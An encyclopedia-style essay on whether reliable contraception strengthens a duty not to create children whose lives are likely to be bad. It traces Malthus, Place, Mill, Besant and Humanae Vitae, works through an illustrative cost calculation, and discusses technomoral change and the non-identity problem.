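# Procreative responsibility after reliable contraception: the duty not to create lives likely to be bad

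## What the duty says and where it came from

Procreative ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about whether, when and under what conditions people may have children. One of its claims is that people ought not to create a child whose life is likely to be bad if they can avoid it without much sacrifice. Economists and social reformers argued over versions of this duty from about 1800 onwards. Most of what they wrote was shaped by the fact that abstinence was then the only dependable way to avoid having children. Contraception has since made births much easier to avoid, so parents can less plausibly say that they could not help having a child.

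### Terms

"Bad" covers two kinds of life. The first is a life not worth living, whose evils outweigh its goods for the person who lives it. The usual example is an infant with a disease that brings severe pain, an early death and little else. The second is a life that is worth living, because its goods outweigh its evils for that person, but that falls well below what people in rich countries today think a child should have. Someone who goes hungry every spring as a child, leaves school at ten and dies at fifty may on the whole be glad to have lived. Hardly anyone defends knowingly creating lives that are not worth living. The disagreement is about poor but worthwhile lives, which most people in history had by the standards of rich countries today.

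A procreative duty governs whether and when to create someone, while a parental duty is a duty to care for a child who already exists. A couple can break either duty and keep the other, for example by conceiving recklessly but raising the child with devotion, or by planning the birth carefully but neglecting the child afterwards.

Choices about having children also differ in whether they change how many people will exist or only which people. If a woman puts off having her only child for five years, she will have a different child, from a different egg and sperm. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called this a same-number choice. A couple deciding whether to have a third child face a different-number choice. Saying that a couple should have waited means comparing two possible children, while saying that they should have stopped at two means comparing a child with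 nobody. Real decisions often mix the two kinds of choice, since couples who start late usually have fewer children.

Whether the act is wrong, whether the person who did it is to blame, and whether the law may interfere are separate questions. Someone who was misled about the facts or had no real choice may do wrong without being to blame. An act can also be both wrong and blameworthy without the law being entitled to interfere, because enforcement would do more damage than the act. The duty's early defenders agreed far more about whether the act is wrong than about blame or the law.

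### Malthus and late marriage

Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow food and that only vice and misery hold it back. In the much larger edition of 1803, excerpted beside the original in *Parallel Chapters from the First and Second Editions*, he added a third check, moral restraint. He meant that people should put off marriage until they could support a family and live chastely until then, but he did not include restraint within marriage.

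Malthus concluded that we have a duty not to marry without "a fair prospect of being able to support our children". A man who earns enough for two children, he wrote, should not put himself in a position where he may have to feed four or five. He thought following this one rule would prevent more misery than all the other virtues together, for two reasons. A man who waits to marry can save, so his household starts with some money. And if labourers in general wait, there will be fewer of them, and employers will have to pay more.

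In *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, Malthus insisted that his plan required no cooperation, since anyone who did his duty would receive its full benefits however many others failed. This is plausible for the savings but cannot be right for wages, which rise only if a great many people hold back from having children at once.

Malthus was more careful about blame than his reputation suggests. He wrote that a man who marries when he probably cannot support children is "guilty of all the evils" that follow for himself, his wife and his offspring. But he excused the man to the extent that the higher classes had deceived him, since the man had always heard that raising subjects for king and country was meritorious. He added that nobody could justly accuse the poor of improvidence until someone had explained to them where their poverty came from. Elsewhere in the *Essay*, he held that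 such a marriage was immoral but that it was not society's place to prevent or punish it. He proposed instead to end parish relief, the local support for the poor, for children of future marriages, which would have first harmed the children whom the duty was supposed to protect.

Malthus set a low standard for the child's prospects. He thought society could impose a positive duty not to have a family one could not support, but he left any further restraint to "choice and taste". He hoped the standard would rise. In most countries, he observed, the poor will not marry and have children if their living conditions are below some wretched minimum. That minimum varies with education, security of property and a taste for comfort, and he wanted government to raise it as high as possible. So as early as Malthus, what counts as a bad enough prospect depends partly on what people are used to.

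Malthus accepted only chastity as a means of limiting births. In an appendix of 1817 he condemned "artificial and unnatural modes of checking population", both as immoral and because they made limiting births too easy. He imagined the equivalent of perfectly reliable contraception, with married couples able to limit their children merely by wishing it. He argued that the fear of a large family would then no longer drive men to work, indolence would spread, and no country would reach its proper population.

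### Place, Carlile and the sponge

Francis Place, a London tailor and radical, accepted Malthus's account of poverty but rejected his remedy, moral restraint. According to the sociologist Norman Himes's *Medical History of Contraception* (1936), Place's *Illustrations and Proofs of the Principle of Population* (1822) was the first treatise on population in English to propose contraception instead. The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham had recommended a contraceptive sponge in 1797 as a way to cut the cost of poor relief. Place's reasons were more personal. According to History of Information's *Francis Place Founds the Birth Control Movement*, he had married at nineteen and believed that marriage had saved him from debauchery. He also knew from experience that early marriage meant many children, and he thought it utopian to ask the poor to wait a decade for sex.

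The book sold badly, and in 1823 Place turned to handbills, which he and his helpers distributed in London and the industrial North. The handbills described a piece of soft sponge on a ribbon, and one version added withdrawal as a fallback. Place's argument was mostly economic. He claimed that having too many workers led to low wages and long hours, and that low wages led to small children working in the mills. He also claimed that young men who feared the expense of a family put off marriage and went to prostitutes instead. He mentioned women for whom pregnancy was dangerous, too. His wage argument relied on the theory that employers have a fixed fund to divide among workers. Economists have long abandoned that theory, though Himes thought the main point of the argument still held. Himes also found no sign that the campaign had an immediate effect on the English birth rate.

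Place wrote mainly about parents, wages and children already in the mills, and much less about wronging a child by conceiving it. His follower Richard Carlile came closer to that idea. In a passage that Annie Besant reprinted in *The Law of Population* (1877), Carlile called it unkind to breed children for disaster, and thought it better for them never to be born than to be "cut off prematurely by disease or famine". He made the same comparison for children who would struggle through lives of poverty and illness, but gave no argument that such lives are worse than never being born.

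### Mill's two grounds

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the clearest early statement that a child can be the victim of being brought into existence. The book argues that society may restrain a person only to prevent harm to others. Mill thought it a misplaced idea of liberty to treat having children as a private matter, as many of his readers would have, since a parent acts for another person and not only for himself. He described causing someone to exist as among the most responsible actions in human life, because the life may turn out "either a curse or a blessing". He called it "a crime against that being" to give someone life without "at least the ordinary chances of a desirable existence".

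In the next sentence Mill gave a second ground. He argued that in a country that is overpopulated, or in danger of becoming so, having more than a very small number of children is a serious offence against everyone who lives by wages, because the added competition for work lowers their pay.

The two grounds involve different victims and apply under different conditions, though readers often confuse them, perhaps because in Victorian England both tended to apply to the same families. If a couple in a thinly settled country with plenty of work have a child they know they will be unable to feed or teach, they wrong the child but no labourer. By Mill's reasoning, a couple in a crowded country wrong other workers by having a sixth child, even if that child will be healthy, well fed and well taught and so has no complaint.

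The offence against workers depends on a claim about wages that was orthodox in 1859 but looks doubtful now. Additional workers are also customers, and real wages in Britain have risen many times over since Mill wrote, while the population has more than doubled. No similar evidence undermines the ground concerning the child, but it faces a philosophical difficulty. Mill did not ask how an act can wrong someone who would never have existed without it, which philosophers now call the non-identity problem.

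Mill also sets the standard by the child's chances at the time of the decision, not by how the life turns out. Parents who had good reason for confidence have not committed his crime even if the child's life goes badly, and parents who gambled may have committed it even if the life goes well. The word "ordinary" ties the standard to what is usual in a society, and whether it can serve as a threshold for wrongdoing is a separate question. A few pages earlier, Mill had said more concretely that parents need a fair prospect of providing food for the child's body and "instruction and training for its mind", which is much more than Malthus required. In the same passage, he says that once the child exists, the parents owe it an education, and that if they fail, the state should see that the child gets one and charge them for it as far as possible.

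Mill went further than Malthus on the law. Several Continental states forbade couples to marry until they could show the means to support a family. Mill held that such laws were within the legitimate powers of the state, though whether they were wise depended on local conditions and feelings. Where legal punishment was inexpedient, he still wanted people to condemn and stigmatize the act. He therefore separated the wrongness of the act from the case for punishing it. But he said little here about excuses, and unlike Malthus he made no allowance for people who had heard all their lives that large families were a public service.

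### The trial of 1877 and Besant's argument

Mill's chapter does not explain how couples were to avoid having children. In England, anyone who explained the means in print risked prosecution for obscenity. In 1877, to test the law, Besant and Charles Bradlaugh, the leader of the National Secular Society, reissued *Fruits of Philosophy*, a contraceptive manual that the Massachusetts physician Charles Knowlton had first published in 1832. The police acted, and the pair were indicted for publishing an obscene book with intent to corrupt public morals. They defended themselves in a four-day trial in the Court of Queen's Bench, before the Lord Chief Justice and a special jury. The Solicitor-General argued that Knowlton's talk of early marriage and small families was a pretext for recommending illicit sex without risk. The jury found that the book was calculated to deprave public morals but cleared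 the defendants of any corrupt motive. The judge treated this as a conviction and sentenced them to six months in prison. An appeal court overturned the judgment the next year on the technical ground that the indictment had not set out the offending words.

Besant published her own pamphlet the same year and dedicated it to the poor of the great cities and the farming districts. She argued that everybody now accepted Malthus's duty not to bring into the world children one cannot support, and that the open question was how to perform it. She rejected late marriage because most people would not wait, and the men who did would keep prostitution alive. Worse, the conscientious would remain childless while the careless had large families. She therefore argued that couples should marry young and limit births within marriage. Against the law and the censors, she concluded that "if the limitation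 be a duty, it cannot be wrong" to give people the information they need to carry it out.

It is a good argument against people who accept the duty and object only to frank speech, but not against those who think the methods themselves are wrong, since a duty to achieve an end never justifies every means. Besant answered these opponents separately. She replied to the charge that contraception is unnatural by saying that lightning conductors are too. She told those who likened it to infanticide that there is no life to destroy before conception, and that by their reasoning every unmarried person also commits infanticide.

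Besant's own version of the duty is close to Mill's in content. She wrote that it is immoral to have children whom one cannot clothe, feed and educate. But she based the duty on the greatest good of the greatest number rather than on a crime against the child. She also added a ground absent from Mill's chapter. She thought that people with consumption (tuberculosis) or insanity in the family might marry but should remain childless for the sake of the vigour of the British race. Eugenicists later based compulsory sterilisation laws on this kind of reasoning. It has no place in a duty owed on account of the child's own life, because it is about the stock rather than the child.

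Some of Besant's evidence was poor. She cited figures showing that unmarried people died younger and were more likely to be in asylums, and took these as proof that celibacy does harm, but the figures would look much the same if sick people married less often. More seriously, she reported on medical authority that women were least likely to conceive midway between their periods. Conception is in fact most likely around then, which physiologists established only in the 1920s and 1930s. Besant did warn that this method was not fully dependable, and she preferred the sponge. Still, a couple in 1877 could accept the duty, follow the best available advice and conceive as a result.

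Some people accepted the duty but not the remedy. Charles Darwin, whom Besant quoted in order to rebut him, agreed that people who could not spare their children abject poverty ought not to marry. But he opposed any great reduction in the natural rate of increase because he feared that mankind would sink into indolence without a severe struggle for existence.

### Responsible parenthood in *Humanae Vitae*

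The Catholic Church arrived at a similar combination by another route. Pope Paul VI issued the encyclical *Humanae Vitae* in July 1968, eight years after the contraceptive pill went on sale. He taught that married couples have duties to God, themselves, their families and society when they decide whether to have children, and that they should weigh their physical, economic, psychological and social circumstances. A couple may exercise what he called responsible parenthood by generously raising a large family or by deciding, for serious reasons, to have no more children for a time or indefinitely.

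The pope ruled out any act before, during or after intercourse that aims to prevent conception. He argued that sex in marriage both unites the couple and is open to new life, and that human beings have no authority to separate those two meanings. He allowed couples with good reason to avoid a birth to confine sex to infertile days, because this uses a natural rhythm rather than obstructing it. Critics have replied ever since that a couple who consult a calendar to avoid a child have the same intention as a couple who use a condom. Most of the commission that advised the pope had already concluded, in 1966, that the Church could change its teaching.

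In the encyclical, Paul VI accepted a weaker form of the duty than Mill's. He required couples to decide conscientiously and allowed hardship as a reason to have no more children. Unlike Mill, he did not teach that having a child with poor prospects can be a crime against that child.

### Methods, from rubber to implants

Contraceptive methods have changed far more than the moral argument has. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock vulcanised rubber in 1843–44, and cheap rubber condoms followed. Himes dates the vaginal diaphragm to about 1880 and the switch to thinner, longer-lasting latex condoms to the early 1930s, when American factories were making about a million and a half condoms a day. The United States approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960. *Introduction*, the opening chapter by Van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues in a book on socially disruptive technologies, credits the pill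 with separating sex from reproduction and helping women into long courses of study such as law and medicine. Its claim that earlier methods never really gave women a choice is too strong, since French and British birth rates had fallen steeply long before 1960. But the pill did give women a highly effective method that they controlled themselves and did not have to use during sex. Plastic intrauterine devices, which a clinician places in the womb, spread in the 1960s, followed by copper and then hormonal versions. Hormonal implants, placed under the skin of the arm, reached the market in the 1980s. These devices work for years without further action by the user, which prevents most of the mistakes that make other methods fail. A woman with an implant who wants a child must first have it taken out.

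A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces how a particular brain works closely enough to behave as its owner would. Nobody has yet built one of a human brain. Philosophers have extended the duty to emulations because whoever started one would be creating someone on purpose and would control the conditions of that life. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that competition could leave most emulations working for little more than the cost of running them.

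## How reliable contraception could change what parents owe

The argument that reliable contraception has increased what couples owe has four premises and a conclusion:

1. There is moral reason not to create someone whose life is likely to be bad.
2. Such a reason amounts to a duty only if people can act on it without giving up more than anyone may fairly demand of them.
3. Before reliable contraception, couples could depend on avoiding births only by giving up sex, and that was too much to demand.
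4. Reliable contraception prevents births at small cost.
5. Therefore couples with reliable contraception have a duty not to create such a life, where earlier couples had no duty or had a good excuse for breaking it.

The conclusion leaves open how to judge births before reliable contraception. Suppose a labourer in 1800 had a seventh child whom he could not feed. Perhaps he did nothing wrong, because giving up sex was too much to ask and so he had no duty to avoid the birth. In that case, contraception has changed which births are wrong. Or perhaps he did wrong but had a good excuse, in which case such births were always wrong and contraception has only removed the excuse.

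Reliable contraception could change what parents owe in four ways. It may give people an ability they lacked, reduce the burden of avoiding a birth, help them foresee a birth, or make a birth something a couple decides rather than something that happens to them. The reduced burden gives the argument most of its force.

### Reason not to create a bad life

Premise 1 is hard to deny for lives not worth living. Someone might still object that life always benefits the person who has it, at least where nobody can ask that person. In *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, Steinbock and McClamrock (1994) reply with the case of an infant with severe physical and mental handicaps. They accept that it makes no sense to ask what the infant would want, because an infant cannot understand the choice between such a life and not existing. But they find it implausible that life must therefore be a good to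 the infant. A baby can be in pain without being able to compare the pain with anything.

The premise is much less secure for lives that are poor but worth living. Whether anyone has wronged such a child is a separate problem, which the argument doesn't need to solve if there is another reason against the birth, such as that the parents could have had a better-off child by waiting. But a weaker reason supports a less demanding duty, so the burden of avoiding the birth matters most for these lives.

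### Whether people could always abstain

Philosophers often say that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what she is unable to do. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, gives the example of a drowning person. A bystander who cannot swim has no duty to swim out, but she can acquire a duty to help if she learns to swim or a boat turns up. He adds that "can sometimes implies ought", so new technology tends to create new obligations. The "sometimes" matters because being able to do something does not by itself create a duty to do it. The bystander who learns to swim acquires a duty because there was already reason to save the person in the water.

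Malthus would have objected that couples could always avoid conceiving by abstaining. The chastity he asked of single men is hard but not impossible. If the duty depends only on being able to avoid conception, people have had it since they learned that sex leads to children, and contraception has only made it easier to fulfil.

Defenders of the argument can reply that whether an act is a duty also depends on how much it demands of a person. A passer-by who can save a stranger by throwing a rope must throw it, but hardly anyone thinks he must give up a kidney to save one. Before reliable contraception, a married couple who already had as many children as they could feed would have had to give up sex for the rest of the wife's fertile years, perhaps two decades, to avoid having more. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022), a study of technology's part in large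 moral changes, follows the historian Hera Cook here. Cook held that modern contraception was new because it let people control their fertility reliably without repressing their sexuality, as abstinence did, or doing major damage to women's bodies, as risky abortions did.

Malthus could still reply that parents bring about the life in question, whereas the passer-by with the rope did not push the stranger into the river. People usually demand more of someone who would cause a harm than of someone who could prevent one. A driver whose brakes are failing must not drive, even if he loses his job. If conceiving a child in destitution is like driving that car, the labourer of 1800 cannot excuse himself merely by showing that abstinence was a heavy burden. This seems right for lives not worth living, but the comparison is weaker for poor yet worthwhile lives, because the driver leaves his victim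 worse off than before and the parents do not.

The change was also less sudden than the third premise implies. The early fall in French and British birth rates came partly through withdrawal, which is unreliable but much less of a burden than abstinence. If the duty depends on how burdensome it is to avoid conception, it arose gradually rather than all at once in 1960, and earlier for couples who had heard of withdrawal or the sponge. Besant's complaint about late marriage, that most people would not wait, is weaker than it looks, because people who were unwilling to wait may still have been able to do so without an unreasonable burden. At most, their general failure to wait is some evidence that the burden was heavy.

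Many wives, though, could not choose to abstain. According to Swierstra, Dutch sexual morality before the pill gave women so little say that people thought rape within marriage was logically and legally impossible. English judges abolished a husband's immunity for raping his wife only in 1991. A wife whose husband would not accept a refusal had no duty to abstain, because she could not. Her inability does not excuse him, since he could have abstained, and Malthus addressed his advice mainly to men.

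The pill gave a wife a method of contraception that did not need her husband's cooperation, so it could make avoiding pregnancy possible for her as well as easier. Swierstra points out that it could also weaken her position. A wife who had refused sex by warning of another pregnancy could no longer give that reason once she had the pill, so she might lose some of the little control she had over sex.

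### How small the cost of contraception is

Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, cite estimates that effective contraception cuts the chance of an unwanted pregnancy from over 85 per cent a year to less than 5 per cent, which means it prevents at least 94 per cent of the pregnancies that would otherwise occur. This supports the part of premise 4 about preventing births, but the part about the burden being small is true of many users but not all. Hopster and colleagues list mood changes, weight gain, nausea, high blood pressure and a higher risk of stroke among the pill's side effects. They also report the criticism that the pill has often left women with sole responsibility for contraception. A couple's duty to prevent a birth does not settle which of them should put up with the side effects.

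Danaher and Sætra also count moral costs, such as having to act against one's own values. A Catholic couple who accept *Humanae Vitae* believe that using the pill is wrong. If they are right, they may not use it and are left with abstinence on fertile days. If they are mistaken, the duty applies to them like anyone else, but their sincere belief may be a good excuse for not meeting it. So people who disagree about the morality of contraception will disagree about whether premise 4 is true, even if they agree on every medical fact.

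### A worked example

Invented numbers can show how a fall in cost might create a duty. Consider one year in a couple's life. Let e be the share of conceptions that a method prevents, q the chance of conceiving without it, p the chance that the child would have a bad life, H the badness of that life, and C the cost of prevention to the couple. Multiplying the first four gives the expected badness that the method prevents. On a simple view, the couple have a duty to use the method when

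e × q × p × H > C

If q is 0.85, p is 0.2 and H is 200, the expected badness with no method is 0.85 × 0.2 × 200 = 34. Abstinence prevents all of it (e = 1), but its burden on a couple, C, is 50. That is more than 34, so a couple who want no child have no duty to abstain. Contraception with an e of 0.9 prevents 30.6 and has a C of only 5, so the same couple have a duty to use it. For a couple who want a child, the burden of going without one adds 60 to C. Contraception then has a C of 65, which is more than the 30.6 it prevents, so they have no duty to use it.

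| Couple and method | Badness prevented | Cost | Duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want no child, abstinence | 34 | 50 | No |
| Want no child, contraception | 30.6 | 5 | Yes |
| Want a child, abstinence | 34 | 110 | No |
| Want a child, contraception | 30.6 | 65 | No |

Strictly, the method leaves the couple without a child only if they would otherwise have had one. Multiplying the 60 by the chance that they would have had one lowers the last two figures to 101 and 50.9, which doesn't change the answers.

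Contraception lets couples avoid a birth without giving up sex, but those who want a child still lose something by not having one. The argument therefore works best for couples who have their own reasons to avoid a birth, most of whom would do so without a duty. It is much weaker for poor parents who want the child, the people moralists since Malthus have most often criticised.

Wanting a child does not always exempt a couple from a duty to avoid conceiving. With these numbers, a couple who do not want a child have a duty to abstain only if the chance of a bad life is above about 29 per cent, but they have a duty to use contraception once it passes about 3 per cent. For a couple who want a child, those thresholds rise to about 65 and 42 per cent. If a couple who want a child face an even chance, as they might when one parent has a disorder that passes to half of his or her children, abstinence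 would prevent 85 units of expected harm but impose a burden of 110, so they have no duty to abstain. Contraception would prevent 76.5 units with a burden of 65, so they have a duty to use it. When the chance is between about 42 and 65 per cent, even a couple who badly want a child have a duty to avoid conceiving, but only because contraception is available.

Couples who can wait give up much less. Andre, Fleck and Tomlinson (2000), in *On Being Genetically "Irresponsible"*, describe a couple whose doctor advises them to delay conceiving for a month, because a medicine the woman has taken would almost certainly leave the child with a physical handicap, such as a shortened limb. They can use contraception for that month and still have a child. Longer delays are a greater burden but can still be justified. Suppose waiting a few years is a burden of 10 for a couple and would lower the chance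 of a bad life from 0.2 to 0.05. Using contraception while they wait prevents about 23 in expected harm for a total burden of 15, so they should wait. Abstinence would prevent 25.5 for a total burden of 60. Malthus would have strongly disapproved of contraception, but it makes his advice to put off having a family far easier to defend, because couples can have sex while they wait.

The same calculations show why a duty to use contraception need not become a duty to give up sex. A couple already using contraception would prevent a further 3.4 by switching to abstinence, at an extra burden of 45. Who is responsible for the child if contraception fails is a separate question.

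The formula also leaves out the four-in-five chance that the child would have a good life. Someone who thinks happy lives are a reason to have children would subtract something for that chance. The value of H is disputable too. For a life not worth living, H can be the amount by which evils outweigh goods. In a poor but worthwhile life, evils don't outweigh goods, so H can only measure how far the life falls below some standard. Anyone who uses H this way has to defend both the standard and the idea that falling short of it counts against creating the life.

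### Whether parents may trade a child's misery against their own costs

Many people will object to the whole calculation. Suppose a couple know that any child of theirs will have a life not worth living, but want one so much that childlessness would be a burden of 200 to them. Contraception would then prevent 153 in harm but impose a burden of 205, so they may have a child under the formula. That is hard to accept, because the child suffers and nothing the parents gain makes up for the suffering.

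In *The Significance of Choice*, lectures he gave at Oxford in 1986, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon sets out a moral theory in which an act is right if it would be required or allowed by principles that no one, suitably motivated, could reasonably reject. He hoped to explain rights and responsibility without reducing them to a single concept such as utility. A child in constant pain could reasonably reject a principle that let people create such a life because they wanted a baby very much. Because the theory does not add up burdens and benefits across people, the happiness of grandparents and neighbours would not strengthen the parents' case, as it would in a simple sum.

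But the objectors cannot exclude the parents' interests altogether. Every pregnancy carries some small risk of a child whose life is not worth living. If nothing on the parents' side could count against that risk, nobody would be permitted to have children. A few philosophers accept that conclusion, but most people who dislike the formula do not. They have to allow some risk, and it is hard to justify that without mentioning what would-be parents lose by never having a child. Scanlon's test can allow for this, since people who want children could reasonably reject a total ban. The parents' interests then count as one person's objection weighed against another's.

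If parents may not weigh their own burdens against a high risk that their child's life will not be worth living, Malthus was right about those births. In that case, they were wrong even before contraception, however hard abstinence would have been, and contraception has only removed an excuse. A ban on such weighing is far less plausible when the child's life would be poor but worth living, because it would imply that most people in history did wrong by having children. For those lives, the burden on parents does seem to matter, and easier prevention could create a duty that did not exist before.

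### Foresight and decision

Contraception barely affects what parents know about the life a child would have. A couple on the pill can predict their future income about as well as a labourer in 1800 could predict his. Genetic tests have changed this for some diseases, and Andre and colleagues counted more than 500 of them by 2000. Contraception does make the birth itself easier to foresee. If a couple have sex a hundred times a year without contraception and have an 85 per cent chance of conceiving over the year, the chance each time is about 2 per cent. They would not have expected to conceive on any particular night, although they very probably would over the year. A woman who has her contraceptive implant removed knows that she is likely to conceive.

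Blame depends partly on foresight. Andre and colleagues distinguish calling prospective parents irresponsible from saying that they acted wrongly. Roughly, a person is irresponsible if she put in too little thought or effort when she could have done more, and so risked an avoidable harm or left others to bear burdens that were hers. She must also have had an obligation to act otherwise, in a matter that people may permissibly try to control. Andre and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two bank tellers. One brings a gun to work against the rules, waits until the bystanders are clear, and shoots a robber in the leg. She may have acted wrongly, but she took care. The other, bored by her third robbery of the month, acts irresponsibly because she ignores the checklist for using dye packs and follows its steps only by luck.

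A couple who study the risks and decide to have a child are not being irresponsible, though they may be making a serious moral mistake. Never giving the matter any thought may be irresponsible even if the child thrives. When thinking ahead could lead only to abstinence or worry, people had some excuse for not doing it. Contraception makes forethought useful, so others can reasonably expect more of it.

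Swierstra makes the stronger claim that technology moves events from fate to choice, so that declining to choose becomes a choice that others may demand people justify. His main example is testing embryos for disease before implantation. Even in that case, he thinks it goes much too far to say that parents who decline the test freely choose to have a handicapped child. The same caution applies to contraception, because a couple who do not use it have accepted a risk of pregnancy but have not necessarily decided to have a child, let alone a child with a bad life.

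*Dworkin on Choice*, a set of class notes from Pomona College, describes the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's view that more choices are not always better than fewer. One of his reasons was that other people can hold someone who has a choice responsible for not making it. In one of his cases, prenatal tests and legal abortion together make it more a matter of choice whether to have a child with a condition such as Down's syndrome. Being held responsible is a burden, but it doesn't show that the parents chose wrongly. Once a birth counts as a decision, it makes sense to ask the parents for their reasons. Whether those reasons are good enough still depends on the child's prospects and on how great a burden avoiding the birth would have been.

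### The pill in research on technomoral change

Since about 2009, philosophers of technology have studied technomoral change, meaning changes in moral norms or judgments partly caused by a new technology. The pill is one of their standard examples. In the decades after its introduction in the Netherlands, Swierstra writes, sex before marriage became acceptable, women's sexual autonomy became a firm principle, the law came to punish rape within marriage, and couples began to plan children rather than accept them as they came. He also holds that the pill made women more accountable for their pregnancies. But he warns against overstating its influence, because many Dutch people went on living by the morality of the 1950s, others had rejected that morality long before, and the wish to have sex without having children is much older than the pill.

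Hopster and colleagues likewise treat contraceptives as a technology that helped enable the sexual revolution but was not its sole cause. They cite estimates that the number of contraceptive users worldwide rose from about 30 million in the early 1960s to about 900 million in the mid-1990s. In their account, technology gives people more options and changes how burdensome each one is. Sometimes a group already thinks a practice is wrong or less than ideal but finds the alternative too burdensome, and an easier alternative lets people act on what they already believe. In other cases, the burden keeps people from seeing that there is a moral question at all.

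The first pattern fits the history of the procreative duty fairly well, since Malthus, Mill and Besant all asserted some version of the duty before reliable methods existed. But the evidence Hopster and colleagues give for the pill is mostly about sexual permission. The share of Americans who thought sex before marriage "not wrong at all" rose from 29 per cent in the early 1970s to 55 per cent by the 2010s. We can't tell from those figures whether people also became stricter about having children in bad conditions. Swierstra's remark about accountability is more relevant, but he offers it as an illustration, without surveys or historical records to support it.

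In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022) look more closely at what people thought when the pill arrived. They criticise the view, which they find in Swierstra's work, that a technology upsets one moral routine until another replaces it. They argue that routines can change quietly and that a technology can unsettle people before anyone has used it. In their view, a change is disruptive when people become unsure which values apply and have to work out an answer with others.

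Their evidence shows that the pill raised different questions for different groups. American adolescents wondered what taking it implied about their attitude to casual sex. Staff and students at a public university in California were unsure whether the campus health service should supply it. Some doctors argued publicly that it was not medical treatment, because women took it for social reasons. Many Catholics became more accepting of contraception in the 1960s, but much of the Church's leadership did not. Black women in the United States had reason to distrust birth control programmes after slavery and coercive treatment in clinics, and some also had to resist black nationalist leaders who wanted them to have more children.

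The last example matters for anyone who advocates a duty not to have children in poor conditions. Nickel and colleagues note that critics questioned the motives of the pill's promoters because of their ties to the eugenics movement. A black woman told in 1965 that she ought not to have children she could not support had good reason to distrust the speaker. Her suspicion would not make the argument from cost unsound, but it helps explain why people with the same new method drew different conclusions from it.

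The pill's history also produced the idea of reproductive autonomy, which many people now understand as a right to decide for oneself whether to have children. Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025), in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, use it as an example of how technologies often change morality through concepts. The concept played a major part in legal debates about contraception and abortion in the second half of the twentieth century, and later in debates about in vitro fertilisation. Someone can have this right and still use it badly, much as people with a right to free speech can wrong others by what they say. In practice, though, a public that thinks of having children mainly as a right may be slow to talk about duties.

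### What is right and what people expect

Most of this research is about what people believe and how they behave. Danaher and Sætra say that they study changes in social morality and take no position on whether moral truth changes. Hopster, Arora and colleagues decline to judge whether the sexual revolution was progress. Nickel and colleagues answer the objection that they can explain only changes in belief by arguing that changes in behaviour always involve some moment of uncertainty too. This argument extends their account to behaviour but doesn't show that any of the new norms are correct.

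Technology can change what a person ought to do, as well as opinions about it, because what a person ought to do depends partly on the facts. The underlying principle can stay the same. Swierstra gives a good example, though he uses it to show how values compete. Before the pill, most Dutch general practitioners discouraged contraceptives because they were unreliable. Patients who trusted them might conceive and then have abortions, and the doctors feared they would share responsibility for those abortions. Once the pill was available, a doctor with the same aim of preventing abortions had to recommend it.

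The argument from sacrifice has the same structure. People should avoid creating bad lives when they can do so at a reasonable sacrifice, and contraception lets more people do so. If that principle is sound, it applied in 1800 too, so the argument doesn't require relativism. Swierstra himself denies that technomoral change implies relativism in any serious sense.

This also helps distinguish a change in duty from a change in opinion. Imagine a society where everyone gets free implants with no side effects, but nobody's views about having children change. By the argument from cost, a couple who want no child and whose child would probably suffer have acquired a duty they do not recognise. Now imagine a society where a campaign persuades everyone that decent people plan their births, but most women cannot get any reliable method. Women there face blame from their neighbours, but their duties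 have not changed. Andre and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Linda McClain, mention a milder version in the United States, where many critics of teenage mothers also opposed the sex education and contraceptive information that would have helped teenagers avoid pregnancy.

However, some duties exist only because people have come to rely on them, and Andre and colleagues think that society partly constructs the obligations of parenthood. Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink consider the expectation that people with smartphones will answer messages quickly. On one view, this expectation is a moral change only if it creates a duty to respond. An expectation that couples will plan births could similarly become a duty, for example where neighbours or taxpayers have agreed to support children on that understanding. But that duty would be owed to the neighbours or taxpayers, and would not depend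 on how the child's life is likely to go.

Expectations of parents can also rise further than easier contraception justifies. Danaher and Sætra report that some researchers think washing machines saved women time, while sceptics argue that people came to expect cleaner clothes and women ended up doing more washing. Something similar may have happened with births. When couples can easily wait until they have savings and a spare bedroom, others may begin to regard a child born without them as a sign of carelessness. Reliable contraception can explain this judgment, but it is not evidence that a child needs a spare bedroom.

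## Whether a child with a hard but worthwhile life has been wronged

Contraception makes it easier to avoid a birth, but that matters only if there is a reason to avoid it. Mill thought the reason was that having a child can be a crime against that child. If the child's life is worth living, it is hard to see what the crime could be.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives her son a bad start, though his life is worth living. If she had waited several years, she could have given a child a much better start. Most people think she should have waited, and with contraception she could have done so without giving up sex or motherhood.

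The natural explanation is that waiting would have been better for her child, but it would not have been better for the son she has, since a later egg and sperm would have produced somebody else. This is the non-identity problem, and it consists of three plausible claims that lead to an implausible conclusion:

1. An act is wrong only if it wrongs someone.
2. An act wrongs someone only if it makes that person worse off than he would otherwise have been.
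3. The girl's choice does not make her son worse off than he would otherwise have been.

If nobody else suffers from the birth, the claims imply that the girl did nothing wrong. Anyone who still thinks she should have waited must reject at least one of them.

The claim about her son is the hardest to reject. A life worth living is no worse than never existing if the two can be compared, and if they can't, there is nothing for him to be worse off than. The other two claims spell out an idea that Parfit put as "what is bad must be bad for someone" and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* calls the person-affecting intuition.

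Some philosophers accept all of this but still argue that a child was wronged. They point out that "the girl's first child" would describe whichever child she had first, so by having him at fourteen she made her first child worse off. Parfit considered this argument and rejected it, because no actual child has lost anything and no familiar moral principle implies that making "her first child" worse off in this sense wrongs anyone.

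### Kavka's slave child

The philosopher Gregory Kavka gave a more shocking example. A couple sign a binding contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to a wealthy man as a slave, for $50,000. The child suffers but has a life worth living. If the couple had refused the contract and had a child anyway, they would very probably have conceived at a different moment, with a different sperm, and had a different child. So the three claims seem to clear them too, though Kavka called what they do "outrageous".

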